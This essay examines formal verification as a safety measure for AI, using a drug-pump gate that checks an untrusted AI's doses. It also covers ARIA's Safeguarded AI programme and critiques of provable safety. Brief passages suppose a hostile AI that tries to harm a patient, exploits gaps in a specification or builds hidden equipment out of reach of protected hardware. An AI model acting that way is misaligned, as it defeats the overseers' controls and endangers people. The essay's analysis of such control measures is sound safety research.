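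| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier of level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. But a high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator covers only an agent's effects in the simulator, which may differ from its effects on the world.

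### A pump that never gives too much

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and more than 100 mg of the drug in the body is dangerous. Let x be the amount in the body, in milligrams. During each hour the body removes a fraction k of the drug, and at the end of the hour the pump adds a dose u.

> World model: x becomes (1 − k)·x + u, where k is always between 0.1 and 0.3.
>
> Specification: x never exceeds 100.

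The AI proposes each dose, and a small fixed program, the gate, approves or rejects it. The gate tracks b, the largest amount the body could contain according to the model. Both b and x start at 0. A dose u would change b to 0.9·b + u, and the gate approves the dose only if this new value is at most 100. If the gate rejects it, the pump gives nothing that hour.

The proof is by induction, like the proof of preservation. Suppose x is at most b before a dose. The body removes at least 10% of the drug, so the new x is at most 0.9·x + u. This is at most the new b, which is 0.9·b + u, and the gate keeps b at or below 100. So x never exceeds 100, whatever doses the AI proposes. The argument holds even if the AI is a huge network or is trying to kill the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise don't require the AI to be built in any particular way.

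Now suppose a doctor prescribes a second drug, which slows removal of the first to 2% an hour. The patient has 100 mg in the body and receives 10 mg an hour, the most the gate allows at that level. After one hour the body contains 108 mg, and after a day about 254 mg. The gate approved every dose correctly, and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof assumes that the body removes at least 10% an hour, and its model leaves out drugs that slow removal.

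The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. It allows a dose of zero, so the gate will always approve one, and the AI may stop the drug without warning. Sudden withdrawal could kill a patient who depends on the drug.

Designers can fix both omissions once they know about them, but each fix has a drawback. If the model allows k to be as low as 0.02, the highest steady dose falls from 10 mg an hour to 2 mg. If k can be 0, the pump can never give the patient more than 100 mg in total. To prevent withdrawal, the designers might also require at least 5 mg an hour. No controller can then meet both requirements for every patient in the model, because at that dose someone who removes 2% an hour would build up to 250 mg.

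### Noticing that the model is wrong

A blood sensor would help with the second drug. After an hour it would show 108 mg, but the model allows at most 100, so the model must be wrong, and the pump could switch to a backup plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car is driving. The University of York gives the example of a car whose designers validated it for particular conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving.

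Monitoring limits the damage, but a guarantee that something never happens has already failed by the time the alarm goes off. The sensor also detects only problems that affect what it measures. If the drug slowly damages the liver, the amount in the blood can look normal throughout. If the backup plan is to stop the pump, it may cause the withdrawal that the specification omitted.

Another option is to accept some chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if this chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved to meet its specification for n steps really does so with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the pump, if ε is 0.1% an hour, this bound is 98% for one day, 49% for 30 days and about 0.02% for a year. A guarantee of 99% for a year requires an ε of about one in a million an hour.

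The formula is correct, but no proof can provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it. Hospital records can show how often patients remove less than 10% of the drug in an hour, but they are much less useful for estimating the chance that the designers forgot something nobody recorded. The track record of similar models would give a rough idea of that chance.

### The UK's programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

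In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the planners had hoped that risky, powerful models might not become openly available, but they did.

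Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million from the cancelled part went into a toolkit that AI agents and people can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann still wants to verify systems that control physical machinery as the tools mature.

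Work on the world outside computers continues on a smaller scale. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents in the world.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) is now a £20 million call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. An earlier American programme provided good evidence that such software can work. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The problem was the labour required, since it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is reducing that labour. In a 2025 benchmark, AI models wrote verified programs for 82%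 of the specifications in the language Dafny, but only 27% of those in Lean.

ARIA limits its promise to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a computer. The promise excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit the physical behaviour of chips. The agency estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

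ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may miss real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail. It therefore plans to pay an independent team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight. That is the right response. A week is short compared with the eight months that Fonseca and colleagues spent, but the attackers will have AI to help them and full access to the builders' work.

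### Does a model have to be precise?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we should not expect strong guarantees against the major AI threats any time soon. A proof is about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or society. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults inside the software, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing. In one analysis, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

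He thinks the most important threats are too complicated to model. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data for such a simulation are also missing. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

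Dickson demands more precision than a proof needs. The proof about the pump uses only a range for k and doesn't simulate a kidney. A model is good enough if it includes everything relevant that the real system can do, even if it also includes a lot that the system can't do. So the complexity of the body doesn't rule out a proof. The hard part is knowing that the range is wide enough, and Dickson is right to be sceptical about that.

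A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he was attacking a harder goal than the one people had proposed. The objection is fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of known sequences without simulating a person, although the list would leave out undiscovered pathogens. But Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for designs that are provably safe for humans, and Dickson is right that this is far beyond what we can do now. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

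They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan to work and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret.

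### Designing things so that proofs are possible

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable and refuse to use any that aren't, much as a type checker rejects programs it can't show to be safe. He adds that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design.

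The point about design is strong, but the point about physics is much weaker. In the discussion that followed, a critic doubted that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could predict the forms ice takes under pressure without experiments. Engineers rely heavily on measurements of materials and machines, and those measurements may not hold in new conditions.

Omohundro also claims that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system has, but the theorem only guarantees proofs of statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in ZFC and open a valve if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the valve never opens, but ZFC can't prove this. And for a physical system, somebody first has to find axioms that describe it correctly.

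His approach works best for coarse limits on machines that people build. Proving that a pump never gives more than 10 mg in an hour requires a model of the pump but not of the patient. Omohundro says he is concentrating on targets like this, including software and hardware that an AI can't break into. One critic pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, beyond the reach of any protected hardware. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term solution is for all AIs to run on one proven infrastructure, but that would require worldwide political agreement as well as proofs.

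### Software yes, values no

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, notes that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. He therefore supports proofs for software but rejects formally specifying human values, because a powerful optimiser would exploit any mistake in the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once an AI optimises for it. They suggest that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For a self-driving car, a collision is much easier to define formally than what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. This approach works for cars, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether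 advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and how.

Dougherty has also given up on proving things about large networks directly. He would rather let an untrusted AI affect the world only through code with a proof that it meets a human-written specification. He calls this one layer of defence among several, since an attacker might still get around it. Even for software, he thinks good specifications are realistic mainly for pure functions. Code that acts on other systems is harder to specify, because nobody can formally specify that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server without a description of that server.

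Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly studying what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

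Each side is partly right about the pump. The model specifies that k is at least 0.1, so a pharmacist who reads it can ask whether that holds for patients with kidney failure. But the model leaves out other drugs entirely, so there is no line to correct, just as there was none with Rust's `MutexGuard`. Finding such omissions takes the kind of work Hatfield-Dodds recommends, and until someone has done it, a proof about the pump adds little.

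Hatfield-Dodds also says that model weights are far too numerous to reason about, which is a good objection to proofs about large networks but not to a gate that checks only their outputs. He doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, companies would have a strong incentive to keep using neural networks instead of the verified code that Tegmark and Omohundro prefer. He still wants formal verification to be one of the approaches the field pursues.

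### Who writes the rules

The designers of a programming language decide how it behaves. If a compiler makes 2 + 2 equal 5, the compiler is wrong, not the language's rule for addition. If the rules turn out to be unsound, the designers can change them, as the WebAssembly working group did after Watt's attempted proof. But if a patient's body doesn't behave as the model of the pump predicts, the model is wrong, and nobody can change the body to fit it.

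The designer of the toy language wrote its evaluation rules and so knows the list is complete. But researchers have to discover the ways a body can respond to a drug, and they can't tell from a list of the known responses whether any are missing.

Mistakes in a model of the world are also harder to find. Random tests of a formal model of a programming language such as Racket take almost no resources, and a failure hurts nobody. But doctors can't give thousands of patients random combinations of drugs to test a model of the drugs' effects.

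Computers are physical too, and heat from a lamp can break Java's type safety guarantee. But engineers build chips to follow written rules and can test them cheaply before anyone relies on them, and they can do much the same for a pump, a lock or a DNA machine. A guarantee can therefore cover what a machine does with fairly high confidence, but a guarantee about the machine's further effects depends on parts of the world that nobody built to follow written rules.

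Those rules can also change because of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A model of traffic could be accurate when the cars go on sale and wrong a year later because the cars have changed how people drive. Milner's theorem, by contrast, is still true of the language he proved it for in 1978.
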